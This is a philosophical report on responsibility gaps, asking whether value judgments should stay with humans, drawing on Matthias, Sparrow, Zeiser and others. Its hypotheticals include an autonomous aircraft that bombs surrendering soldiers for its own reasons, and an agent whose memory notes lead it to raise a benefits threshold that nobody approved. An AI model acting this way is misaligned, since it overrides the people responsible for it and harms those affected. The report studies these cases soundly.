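# Responsibility gaps as a reason to keep value judgments with humans

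## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes an outcome for which no human is properly responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. Philosophers discuss these gaps mostly in connection with learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules someone wrote. Some conclude that certain decisions should stay with people. This report concerns decisions that depend on a value judgment, which is a judgment of what matters and how much.

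The best-known statement of the idea is a page of office training material, usually dated to 1979 and credited to IBM. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

The evidence for the date and the company is thin. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traced the image to a February 2017 tweet, which he believes was its first appearance online. The user who posted it, @bumblebike, has said that it came from internal training in 1979, and wrote in 2021 that a 2019 flood had destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing asked the IBM Corporate Archives about the page, and an archivist searched the collection several times without finding it. The page could still be genuine, since according to Wareing, branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. In *AI decision-making*,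 a January 2025 article on IBM's own website, Bonderud credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source. The attribution therefore rests, as far as anyone has established, on one person's account, though the argument does not depend on who wrote the line.

### Five premises

The slide moves from a claim about computers to a claim about what people ought to do, and a reader could accept the first without accepting the second. Its focus on management decisions is also odd, since many of them are routine and many grave decisions, such as which patient a hospital treats first, are not management decisions. The reconstruction below instead concerns value judgments that have serious consequences. Neither IBM nor any philosopher named here sets out the argument in exactly these steps.

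1. Someone ought to be answerable for each consequential value judgment.
2. An AI system cannot be answerable for one.
3. When an AI system makes the judgment, no human is answerable for it either.
4. When a human makes or approves the judgment, someone is answerable for it.
5. Having someone answerable is worth what it costs in worse decisions.

If all five premises are true, people should make these judgments, or at least approve them, even where a machine would judge better. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that something is missing when a machine decides. Premise 4 is needed to show that bringing a person back would supply it, and premise 5 to rule out that doing so would do more harm than leaving the gap.

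Philosophers dispute each of the ideas this claim rests on. The case for wanting someone answerable is easiest to see from the position of the person affected by a decision. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), Trystan Goetze compares a loan applicant who deals with a human advisor to one who deals with a computer. The applicant with a human advisor can ask for reasons, challenge them as flawed or biased, and complain to a supervisor or regulator. The one dealing with a computer may get no reasons and may not know whom to petition. Goetze adds that this problem remains however good the system is, because even the most accurate system will make some errors and a technically correct output can still do harm.

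Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI opens up responsibility gaps but denies that much of value is lost. Gogoshin argues that blaming and praising are flawed practices that do documented harm, and that what people ought to care about does not depend on them. This objection is stronger if premise 1 requires someone to blame than if it requires someone who will give reasons. Gogoshin counts answerability among the notions that avoid the usual metaphysical doubts about whether anyone truly deserves blame.

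The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that opinions also differ on whether only humans can be morally responsible, although Goetze is confident that no existing computer system has the necessary capacities. The claim that no human is answerable when a machine decides comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 work and Robert Sparrow's 2007 work on autonomous weapons. An obvious reply is that there are usually people nearby who could be held responsible. Bonderud describes an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. Police arrested the driver, who admitted to looking at a phone. Bonderud thinks one could also blame the company, the programmers or the safety regulator, but quotes a consultant, Guy Pearce, warning that shared accountability often ends as no accountability.

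Human approval may be no more than the "rubber-stamping" that worries Zeiser (2024) in *Owning Decisions*. Research has also repeatedly found human decisions flawed and biased, which suggests that keeping people in charge could have serious drawbacks. Goetze replies that computer systems often pick up the same biases from records of past human decisions. If so, the drawbacks will vary by use, and nobody can settle premise 5 in general.

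### Three senses of responsibility

The word on the slide is "accountable", while the premises above have "answerable". Philosophers distinguish these two senses of responsibility from each other and from a third, attributability. In an invented example, a caseworker in a benefits office refuses a claim for support.

The refusal is attributable to her if it expresses her values, for example if she thinks it worse to pay someone who does not qualify than to turn away someone who does. The idea comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who in 1996 distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* presents his view as being that conduct that comes from a person's values reveals something morally important about that person. Conduct under hypnosis does not reveal this.

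The other kind of responsibility Watson describes is accountability. The caseworker is accountable if others can properly blame or sanction her for the refusal. Blame can hurt, so it raises questions of fairness that attribution does not. Watson allows that we might blame someone less if "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard for them to develop respect for the relevant standards, even though the bad conduct is plainly their own.

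David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued that a full theory of responsibility needs a third sense, answerability. The caseworker is answerable if the claimant, or anyone else with standing, can properly ask her to explain and justify what she did. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, brings out a detail that matters for value judgments. On Shoemaker's view, an answerable person must be able to say both what counted in favour of her act and why she chose it over the alternative, so she must be able to see the reasons on the other side. The caseworker must be able to explain why she refused the claim when she could have paid it.

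A person can be responsible in one of the three senses but not the others. Shoemaker thinks that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him and earns disdain, but that he is not answerable for it, because he cannot grasp other people's interests as reasons. He is not accountable either, in Shoemaker's sense, since anger at a wrongdoer demands an acknowledgment he cannot give. Talbert doubts this last step. People stay angry with committed torturers, and with the dead, when they have little or no hope of an acknowledgment, so some blame may not depend on the possibility of a reply.

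Angela Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, being responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it, which is why nobody is responsible for their height or heartbeat. What Shoemaker calls accountability is then just answerability in cases where someone has broken a specific obligation to others. If Smith is right, there is only one kind of responsibility gap to look for, rather than three. If Shoemaker is right, an arrangement could close one kind of gap and leave another open. For example, an office might always have somebody to reprimand but nobody who could justify its decisions. The slide uses a single word and does not distinguish these kinds of responsibility.

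### Control, knowledge and legal liability

Most philosophers think that blame is fair only if the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, both conditions appear in Aristotle, who thought that praise and blame apply to actions that originate in the agent and are done knowingly.

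The knowledge condition is the more complicated of the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury, but his ignorance ordinarily excuses him. It does not excuse him if it was his own fault, for instance if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign explaining the button. He is then to blame for the injury because he is to blame for the earlier lapse. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding responsibility for an outcome in an earlier choice that the person controlled.

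Writers also disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some say he must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow. Others require only a belief that someone might come to harm, and most state the requirement as reasonable foreseeability. This matters for learning systems. A manager might install one in the benefits office knowing that it will treat some claimants wrongly, but never imagining that it will turn down nearly everyone who has recently moved house. Under the first requirement the manager did not know enough to deserve blame for those refusals, but under the second the manager did. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends partly on a dispute about foresight that is not specific to computers.

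Philosophers called attributionists hold the more radical view that a person can be blamed for conduct that reflects their evaluative judgments, whether or not they had control over it. They would give little weight to the manager's lack of control over each refusal and would ask whether the refusals reflect any judgment the manager made.

Liability differs from all of these. It is a legal duty to pay or make good, and it may hold without any moral fault. Goetze recalls Helen Nissenbaum's proposal from the 1990s that the law should hold software developers strictly liable for their products, much as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be liable for harm even when they have technically done nothing wrong. Such a rule would get a wrongly refused claimant some money, but it would not make anyone blameworthy or provide a person who could justify the refusal. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*,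 a chapter that separates answerability from liability in the criminal law, argues that whoever holds a person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. A liable company can discharge its duty by paying, without anyone having to listen to an answer.

### Predictions and value judgments

The premises concern value judgments, which in practice are hidden inside decisions that look factual. In the benefits office example, the rules on who qualifies are fixed, but the evidence in a file is often incomplete, so the office must act on a probability. Whether an applicant qualifies is a question of fact, and an estimate of 0.3 that they do is a prediction. If the estimates are sound, about 30 of every 100 applicants who receive that figure qualify, and the office can check this later by investigating a sample.

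The prediction alone is not enough to decide whether to pay. The office could refuse someone who qualifies or pay someone who does not, and it needs a view of how bad one mistake is compared with the other. Suppose a wrongful refusal is 5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Call the badness of a wrongful payment 1 and the probability that the applicant qualifies *p*. The expected badness is then 5*p* for refusing and 1 − *p* for paying. Paying is better when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/6. If the two mistakes are equally bad, paying is better when *p* exceeds 1/2.

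An applicant with a 0.3 probability of being eligible is above the 1/6 threshold and below the 1/2 threshold, so the office pays under the first weight and refuses under the second. Paying 100 such applicants would mean about 70 wrongful payments, and refusing them all would mean about 30 wrongful refusals. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the 30 refusals count as 150, which is worse than the 70 payments. If the two errors are equally bad, refusing looks right because it produces fewer of them.

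Both offices have the same files and believe the same facts. Investigating a sample could show that the probability of 0.3 was wrong, but not that the weight of 5 was. Better prediction would make the choice of weight matter less often, since fewer applicants would fall between 1/6 and 1/2, and with perfect prediction it would not matter at all in this example. Without perfect prediction, what happens to the applicants in that range depends on somebody's view of how bad the two mistakes are.

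Now suppose that nobody in the office states a weight. A supplier trains a system to reproduce the decisions in ten years of files, and the resulting system pays when the probability *p* that a claimant qualifies is above 1/4. That is the threshold for an office that counts a wrongful refusal as 3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, because 3*p* exceeds 1 − *p* exactly when *p* exceeds 1/4. It is hard to say who chose the 3. The legislature decided who qualifies, but did not say how to treat doubtful cases. Some of the old caseworkers were generous and others strict, and the figure may be a blend that none of them would have accepted. The supplier's engineers chose the files and the training method, perhaps without knowing that their choices would produce such a figure. The manager signed a contract for a system that would match past practice.

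The 3 may not even reflect anyone's values. Caseworkers who read the evidence badly could make the same decisions as caseworkers who read it well but cared less about wrongful refusals, so we can't tell from the decisions alone which happened.

One can still argue that the manager is answerable, because the manager could have asked what threshold the system used, worked back to the weight, and changed it. But a claimant at 0.2 who is turned down by the system is in a worse position than one turned down by a caseworker on the same evidence. The caseworker could have been required to explain why she refused when she could have paid, and any honest answer would have included, in some form, how much weight she gave to the harm of a wrongful refusal.

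## Why a learning system may leave no one to blame

The debate on responsibility gaps began with Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that keep changing after someone puts them to work. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.

### Control and the operating manual

For Matthias, being responsible means either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others can rightly resent, censure or praise her. Like most philosophers, he thinks responsibility requires control, which he takes to include knowing the relevant facts.

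The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave in normal use. The operator can then predict what the machine will do and use it for her own ends, so she is responsible for the results as long as it behaves as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be implicit. Everybody knows how candles behave, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

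Some accidents already fall outside this scheme. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He claims that learning machines make such cases common, and gives four examples.

In the first case, the Mars vehicle steers itself. It records a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, estimates how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered after landing.

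The second example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own program since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias accepts this defence even if the manufacturer can prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time. He allows that a manufacturer who hid the dangers might be responsible for selling such lifts, but treats that as a separate issue.

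He also considers a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. He leaves open whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible. The case for "nobody" looks weaker than in the other examples, since a company that sells a toy able to change its own gait could foresee that the toy might hurt someone, even if the company did not foresee galloping.

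The next part of this section discusses the remaining example, a cancer classifier, which raises a separate difficulty. In all the examples, the programmer has lost some control over the product. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers called parameters, has no list of rules to read and correct, so people can only test it and watch what it does. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, reduces control further when it continues while the system is in use, because the system keeps changing as people test it. It also makes some mistakes unavoidable, since the system has to try worse actions to find better ones.

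Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. He therefore calls for morality and law to adapt. Someone who wants people to keep certain decisions is choosing the first option, which he rejects.

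### The value judgment in the cancer case

The classifier, developed by Zhou and colleagues, identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to call a sick patient healthy, and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias accepts that a false alarm can do serious financial, practical and emotional harm. He does not think the programmer is responsible for that harm, because the programmer did the best he could by guarding against missed cancers and everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand.

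Yet the programmer had decided that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. Matthias notes this in a footnote and adds that the decision was correct. That decision is the same kind of value judgment as the benefits office's view of wrongful refusals.

The design reflects the judgment. The system runs several neural networks on each cell and classifies the cell as normal only if all of them do. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are three networks, that each is wrong about 1 cell in 10, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would miss 28 of every 1,000 cancerous cells and raise a false alarm over 28 of every 1,000 normal ones. Requiring unanimity for a normal result cuts the misses to 1 but raises the false alarms to 271. If the two kinds of cell are equally common, the stricter rule adds 243 false alarms to avoid 27 misses, so it is better only if a miss is more than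 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Real networks tend to share mistakes, so the actual figures would differ, but choosing a voting rule still means judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

A patient who receives a false alarm might ask why the machine got her cells wrong, and perhaps nobody can tell her. She might also ask why it raises so many false alarms. The programmer can answer that missing a cancer can kill, which he judged to be much worse than a false alarm. He can give this answer even though he could not foresee her particular case. Similarly, a doctor can justify ordering a biopsy for every doubtful shadow without knowing which patients will turn out to be healthy.

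This weakens the use of Matthias to support premise 3, which says that no human is answerable when an AI system makes a value judgment. In the cancer case, a human made the value judgment and the machine made the prediction. Unpredictable errors show only that nobody could have foreseen the particular outcome. It may be wrong for a programmer to make that judgment instead of doctors or patients, but anyone who objects to this accepts that a human made it.

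The lift contains a similar judgment. A system that minimises total waiting time treats one person's half-hour wait as no worse than thirty people waiting a minute each. If the manufacturer had told it to minimise the sum of the squared waits, the half-hour wait would have counted as 900 and the thirty short ones as 30 in total, and the executive would have been much less likely to miss his meeting. The manufacturer can fairly say that it did not foresee his wait, but it did have a part in deciding how much long waits matter.

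The argument is stronger when nobody chose the ratio, as in the benefits office whose system learned a ratio of 3 from old files, or when learning can change the ratio after the last person has checked it.

### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues from a case in which an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The bombing is not caused by a targeting error or confused orders. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

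In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers of an autonomous weapon is fair only if they were negligent. If they told the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who deploy it take on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

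The armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would for artillery. An officer who orders long-range shelling knows that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that this comparison may be good enough if the weapon is merely unpredictable, which is a problem for Matthias, whose case rests largely on unpredictability. Sparrow objects instead that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He admits that the nature of this freedom "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also thinks existing weapons are still comparable to artillery, so his argument against blaming the commander applies only to future weapons, with a kind of autonomy that he does not explain.

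Sparrow does not think the machine itself can be held responsible. He argues that a responsible agent must be one that can fittingly be punished, which requires the ability to suffer, and he doubts machines will ever have that ability.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how something could be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility and still not be responsible itself. Children make their own choices in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand the moral side of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. This is true even if the children are reliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the intended person than a bomb dropped from a great height. One reply is that people do severely blame commanders who use children. But they blame them mainly for sending children to fight, which leaves open who is responsible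 for each killing.

Sparrow bases his argument on just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight wars. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that otherwise we treat him like vermin. In his view, the enemy's grieving relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow adds that, in practice, nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. Accidents for which no one is to blame will always happen in war, so he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame for something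 he could not control.

This is a strong defence of premise 1 for decisions to kill, but it would need adjusting for a benefits office, because refusing a claim does not treat the claimant as vermin. The relatives' entitlement to an explanation carries over better, and Sparrow's example shows that an explanation alone would not satisfy it. The aircraft had reasons, and investigators might recover them from its records, but the relatives would still lack a person who had acted on those reasons and could defend or regret them.

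### Why both expect supervision to fail

An obvious remedy is to have a person check each decision. Matthias calls this the trivial solution in the cancer case. He says it misses the purpose of the machine, which is meant for places without an expert and would not be needed if one were always available.

He thinks supervision fails when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, as with radar-based flight control, or when it works too fast and handles too many variables, as with the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He also mentions cost. He lists the rural clinic under information, but it seems to belong under cost, because someone could pay a pathologist to check the diagnosis from the same slides.

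Sparrow expects oversight to fail because of military competition. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project insisted to him that a human operator would approve any use of lethal force, but Sparrow doubts that this will last. Air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and enemies can jam or destroy the radio links that connect a weapon to its supervisor. Once one country fields weapons that work without supervision, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer that sorts radar signals into friend and foe, so Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible if the computer is wrong.

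Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that submarines must keep radio silence before and during combat, which rules out remote control, and that drone operators get bored and tired and cost money. He suggests that a global treaty may be the only way to stop countries from developing these weapons.

These predictions fit some decisions better than others. A benefits office has no enemy jamming its signals, and a claimant can usually wait a day for a decision. The pressure there would come from cost. Speed matters even less for the value judgment itself. Nobody could approve each movement of 16 lifts, but a building's managers could take a month to decide how much worse a long wait is than several short ones.

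### More than one gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has treated four distinct problems as one.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong | A road crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
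| Public accountability | Officials who explain their actions to a public forum | A government that relies on private software whose makers the public cannot easily question |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duties to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil them | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

What they call moral accountability is close to Shoemaker's answerability, and their culpability is close to his accountability, so the names can mislead. The last row concerns whether people will prevent future harm, while the others concern what happens after a decision.

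Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias dealt only with culpability. His definition of responsibility mentions explaining oneself when asked, but his examples all concern whom it would be fair to hold responsible for a mishap.

They also argue that learning is only one of several causes of responsibility gaps. Large organisations had the same problem before AI, because each person contributes a little and nobody controls the result. This is known as the problem of many hands. Drawing on public administration research, they describe how digital systems move discretion from officials who meet citizens to the programmers and data analysts behind the software. Those people are harder for the public to question, especially when they work for private contractors. In some US states, contractors who ran welfare systems could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

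If an office can lose track of who is responsible even without a learning system, then removing the system and leaving the value judgments to people will not necessarily make anybody answerable. Instead of removing the system, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and so that someone understands it well enough to answer for it.

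Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), reads Matthias as worried mainly about who pays for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him differently, and both readings are possible because Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Danaher thinks strict liability or insurance can solve the payment problem fairly easily, and that the wish to punish is the harder problem.

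Danaher argues that when someone suffers harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Experiments suggest that people punish in proportion to blame, even if they claim to care more about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But the robot lacks the mental capacities that would make punishment deserved, and its makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Even when the makers deserve a little blame, a large team shares it, and it is much too small to match the harm. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

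A strict retributivist, who believes in punishing people only because they deserve it, can reply that there is no gap, since no guilty person goes free. Danaher accepts this point but worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied desire to punish. They may punish a scapegoat or lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody. He adds that people might also become more open to the views of those who oppose retribution.

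People might also blame the robot. Danaher cites a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, but less responsible when it explained what it was doing. He thinks a robot's explanations should be irrelevant to blame, and worries that companies could design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) is meant to undermine confidence in the retributive intuitions themselves by explaining where they come from.

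Danaher does not object to using autonomous robots, and his argument gives little support to keeping humans in charge. It does suggest a risk in doing so, because a person who approves a machine's decisions would be a convenient target for people who want someone punished, whether or not she deserved it.

### Do current systems learn during operation?

Matthias predicted that practically useful machines would have to keep learning while in use. Today's AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps. But according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most of them run on frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed after training, because constant updating is costly and complex.

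*In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep learning, gives a further reason. Before and after release, developers gather test results, safety reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval for one exact set of parameters, so changing the parameters throws that evidence into doubt. Matthias saw a similar difficulty with a machine that changes while people test it, and developers have mostly avoided it by keeping the parameters fixed.

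However, an agent's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, finds that they adapt mostly by looking things up in stored experience, notes and collections of skills. In *Memento-Skills*, the model stays the same, but its decisions change because the memory it draws on has changed. Matthias's Mars vehicle worked in much the same way, storing images of the ground and later looking for similar ones. The lift is less like present agents because it rewrote its own parameters, although *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, describes methods for updating a model's parameters while it is in use.

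People lose less control if an agent's memory consists of readable notes, because someone can open it and delete a bad entry, much as Matthias says people could inspect and correct the facts in older, rule-based programs. But people still could not be sure what the model would do with the remaining notes.

Some writers now use the idea of a responsibility gap without relying on learning during operation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies Matthias's term to people who seek personal advice from language models. It cites the difficulty of explaining a particular reply, false statements and flattery, and the number of companies and people involved, each of whom can blame another. It also lists statelessness, meaning that the model retains nothing from one exchange to the next, which is nearly the opposite of Matthias's premise. These are real obstacles to blame, but they support a weaker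 conclusion than his, because they make behaviour hard to predict and explain, while he claimed that prediction was impossible in principle.

Better testing would not satisfy Matthias, because a statistic such as "97% of lifts work nearly perfectly" cannot be used to predict which lift will fail or when. For a value judgment, though, the statistics are what matter, because the pattern of decisions reveals the weight given to each kind of mistake. The benefits office could test its system on a few hundred invented files and find that it pays above a probability of 1/4. If the system is frozen and keeps no memory, the finding will still hold next month.

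An agent that keeps notes on its cases can change the threshold for payment itself. Suppose that after a run of fraud investigations, its notes lead it to raise the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2. Applicants whose chance of qualifying lies between those values would stop receiving money. The office would then be treating refusing a qualified applicant as no worse than paying an unqualified one, although nobody there had decided that the two mistakes were equally bad.

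## Why no one may own the values behind a decision

Matthias and Sparrow write about machines that act on someone's behalf, such as vehicles and weapons. Zeiser observed in 2024 that most AI systems instead advise a person, who makes the final decision. That person can usually be held accountable for the decision. Zeiser argues that it may still not be attributable to them, because it can reflect value judgments they never made.

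Zeiser starts from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Interpreters disagree about whether the rule protects people from errors and discrimination or preserves human responsibility or dignity. Zeiser asks what makes a decision human in a way that matters ethically, since a person can make the final decision while contributing almost nothing to it.

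### Susan and the ranking

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who must choose one of many applicants for a job. If she read every application herself, she would judge them by her own values. She wants gender balance and diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses a system that ranks the applications and recommends promising candidates. She broadly understands the system, but not how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how it handles a candidate's stated commitment to diversity.

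Suppose the choice comes down to two candidates, Ana and Ben, and nobody disputes their scores out of 10. Ana has 8 for experience and 5 for teamwork, while Ben has 5 and 9. If Susan cares equally about the two qualities, she should prefer Ben, whose average is 7 to Ana's 6.5. If the system gives experience 70% of the weight, Ana wins by 7.1 to 6.2. The system has made no factual mistake about either candidate. But if Susan hires Ana because the system ranked her first, she unknowingly acts on a view of what matters that is not her own.

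By Zeiser's definition, an attributability gap occurs when a person uses a decision tool that presupposes certain values, those values significantly influence the outcome, and the person has not endorsed them as her own. If Ana had beaten Ben on both qualities, the weights would not have affected the outcome, so that decision would have had no gap.

The definition covers only the person using the tool. An engineer at the supplier may have chosen the 70% deliberately and be able to defend it, in which case the engineer owns the value judgment even though Susan does not. Premise 3 requires a case in which nobody owns it, as with the weight that the benefits office's system learned from old files.

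Suppose the system happens to weigh experience and teamwork equally, as Susan does. It recommends Ben, and she would have chosen him anyway. Zeiser thinks this isn't enough to make the decision hers, because it expresses her agency only if she had some insight into what the system treats as valuable. If the supplier raised the weight on experience to 70% overnight, Susan would follow the new ranking just as readily and hire Ana. Her choices depend on the supplier's weights, whether or not those match her values.

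Zeiser's own comparison makes this less clear. He builds on Zheng's work on implicit bias, which distinguishes morally between people who would endorse a bias's influence if they knew about it and people who would not. Biased behaviour is attributable to the first group. By that test, the decision to hire Ben is attributable to Susan, because she would approve of equal weights if she saw them. Zeiser requires actual insight, which is easier to defend as a condition of answerability. Susan may share the system's values, but if she never compared the two candidates, she cannot say why she chose Ben over Ana.

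The loss is more serious when the hidden values are bad. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, who runs hiring at a company, rejects an applicant named April on a system's advice. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses, though he would have been in all three if he had rejected April out of his own prejudice. He did not know that he was discriminating, he cannot explain the recommendation, and the rejection reveals nothing about his values. This conclusion depends on Herbert's good reason for trusting the system. Without the accreditation, others could fairly blame him for relying on it.

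A ranking also determines whom the recruiter considers. In the most automated of the hiring processes that *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) compares, the system alone excludes candidates below a cut-off, and no person sees them. If Susan interviews the top 20 of 500 applicants, she may choose among them entirely by her own values, but she cannot choose Ben if the system ranked him 21st.

### Recommending and describing

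Zeiser distinguishes prescriptive systems, which recommend an action, from descriptive systems, which provide information and leave the choice of action to the user.

A prescriptive system has to assume an aim, acceptable ways of reaching it, and a way of weighing costs and side effects. Some of these assumptions are uncontroversial, such as that medicine aims at patients' health. But doctors may disagree about which side effects are acceptable, and near the end of a patient's life they may disagree even about the aim.

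One of Zeiser's examples is a neural network that Yang and colleagues built for breast cancer. It uses past cases to estimate how likely a clinician is to choose each therapy, and its developers suggest that physicians can read these probabilities as recommendation scores. This turns a prediction of what doctors do into advice about what a doctor should do. A high score may reflect a widely shared view about how much suffering is worth a longer life, but no one has to state that view, so it is hard for a physician to know what she would be endorsing by following the score.

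Zeiser argues that descriptive systems raise this problem too, because information carries value judgments. He includes systems that only classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. He draws on philosophers of science, including Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, who argue that collecting and presenting evidence for a claim usually involves values that have nothing to do with evidence. A doctor who relies on a label from Matthias's cancer classifier, for example, also relies on its designers' view of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

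A system that reports a probability in place of a label would leave that judgment to the doctor, but the developers would still have to decide which outcome the probability refers to. Zeiser mentions COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. The developer of a tool like this could count any new arrest as reoffending, or only a new conviction, and a judge who sees only a high score would not know which. In the benefits office, the law defines who qualifies, so the supplier has little room to choose, but no law defines a promising job candidate. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes a recruiter who can override any ranking but has no part in defining the "high performer" that the system looks for.

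Choosing data involves value judgments as well. Zeiser cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made more mistakes with darker faces and women's faces, and the most with darker women's faces. The main cause was unrepresentative training data, which Zeiser attributes to carelessness, not a deliberate choice. But he does not think developers can fix the problem by finding neutral data. They have to decide which groups the data should represent and in what proportions, which requires a view about past injustice and what fair representation would be.

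Language models can influence a decision even earlier. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research, describes how these models now propose criteria in ordinary language, and warns that some may be plausible inventions with no evidence behind them. A manager who asks a model what to look for in a new employee may weigh all the criteria herself, but she is unlikely to give any weight to a quality that neither she nor the model listed.

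### Three remedies

Zeiser considers three ways to ensure that a decision belongs to the person who makes it. The decision-maker could endorse the system's values, adjust them to match her own, or use a system that contains no values.

Susan can endorse the values behind a decision only if she knows what they are. Some explanation methods show which change in the input would have changed the output. Susan might learn, for example, that Ana would have come second with an experience score of 6. She would then know that experience mattered, but not whether it deserved so much weight. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a result, have a similar limitation. Zeiser quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who say that users need to know whether it was reasonable for the model to use a region, and a map can show only which regions it used. He therefore prefers systems simple enough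 for users to understand from the start.

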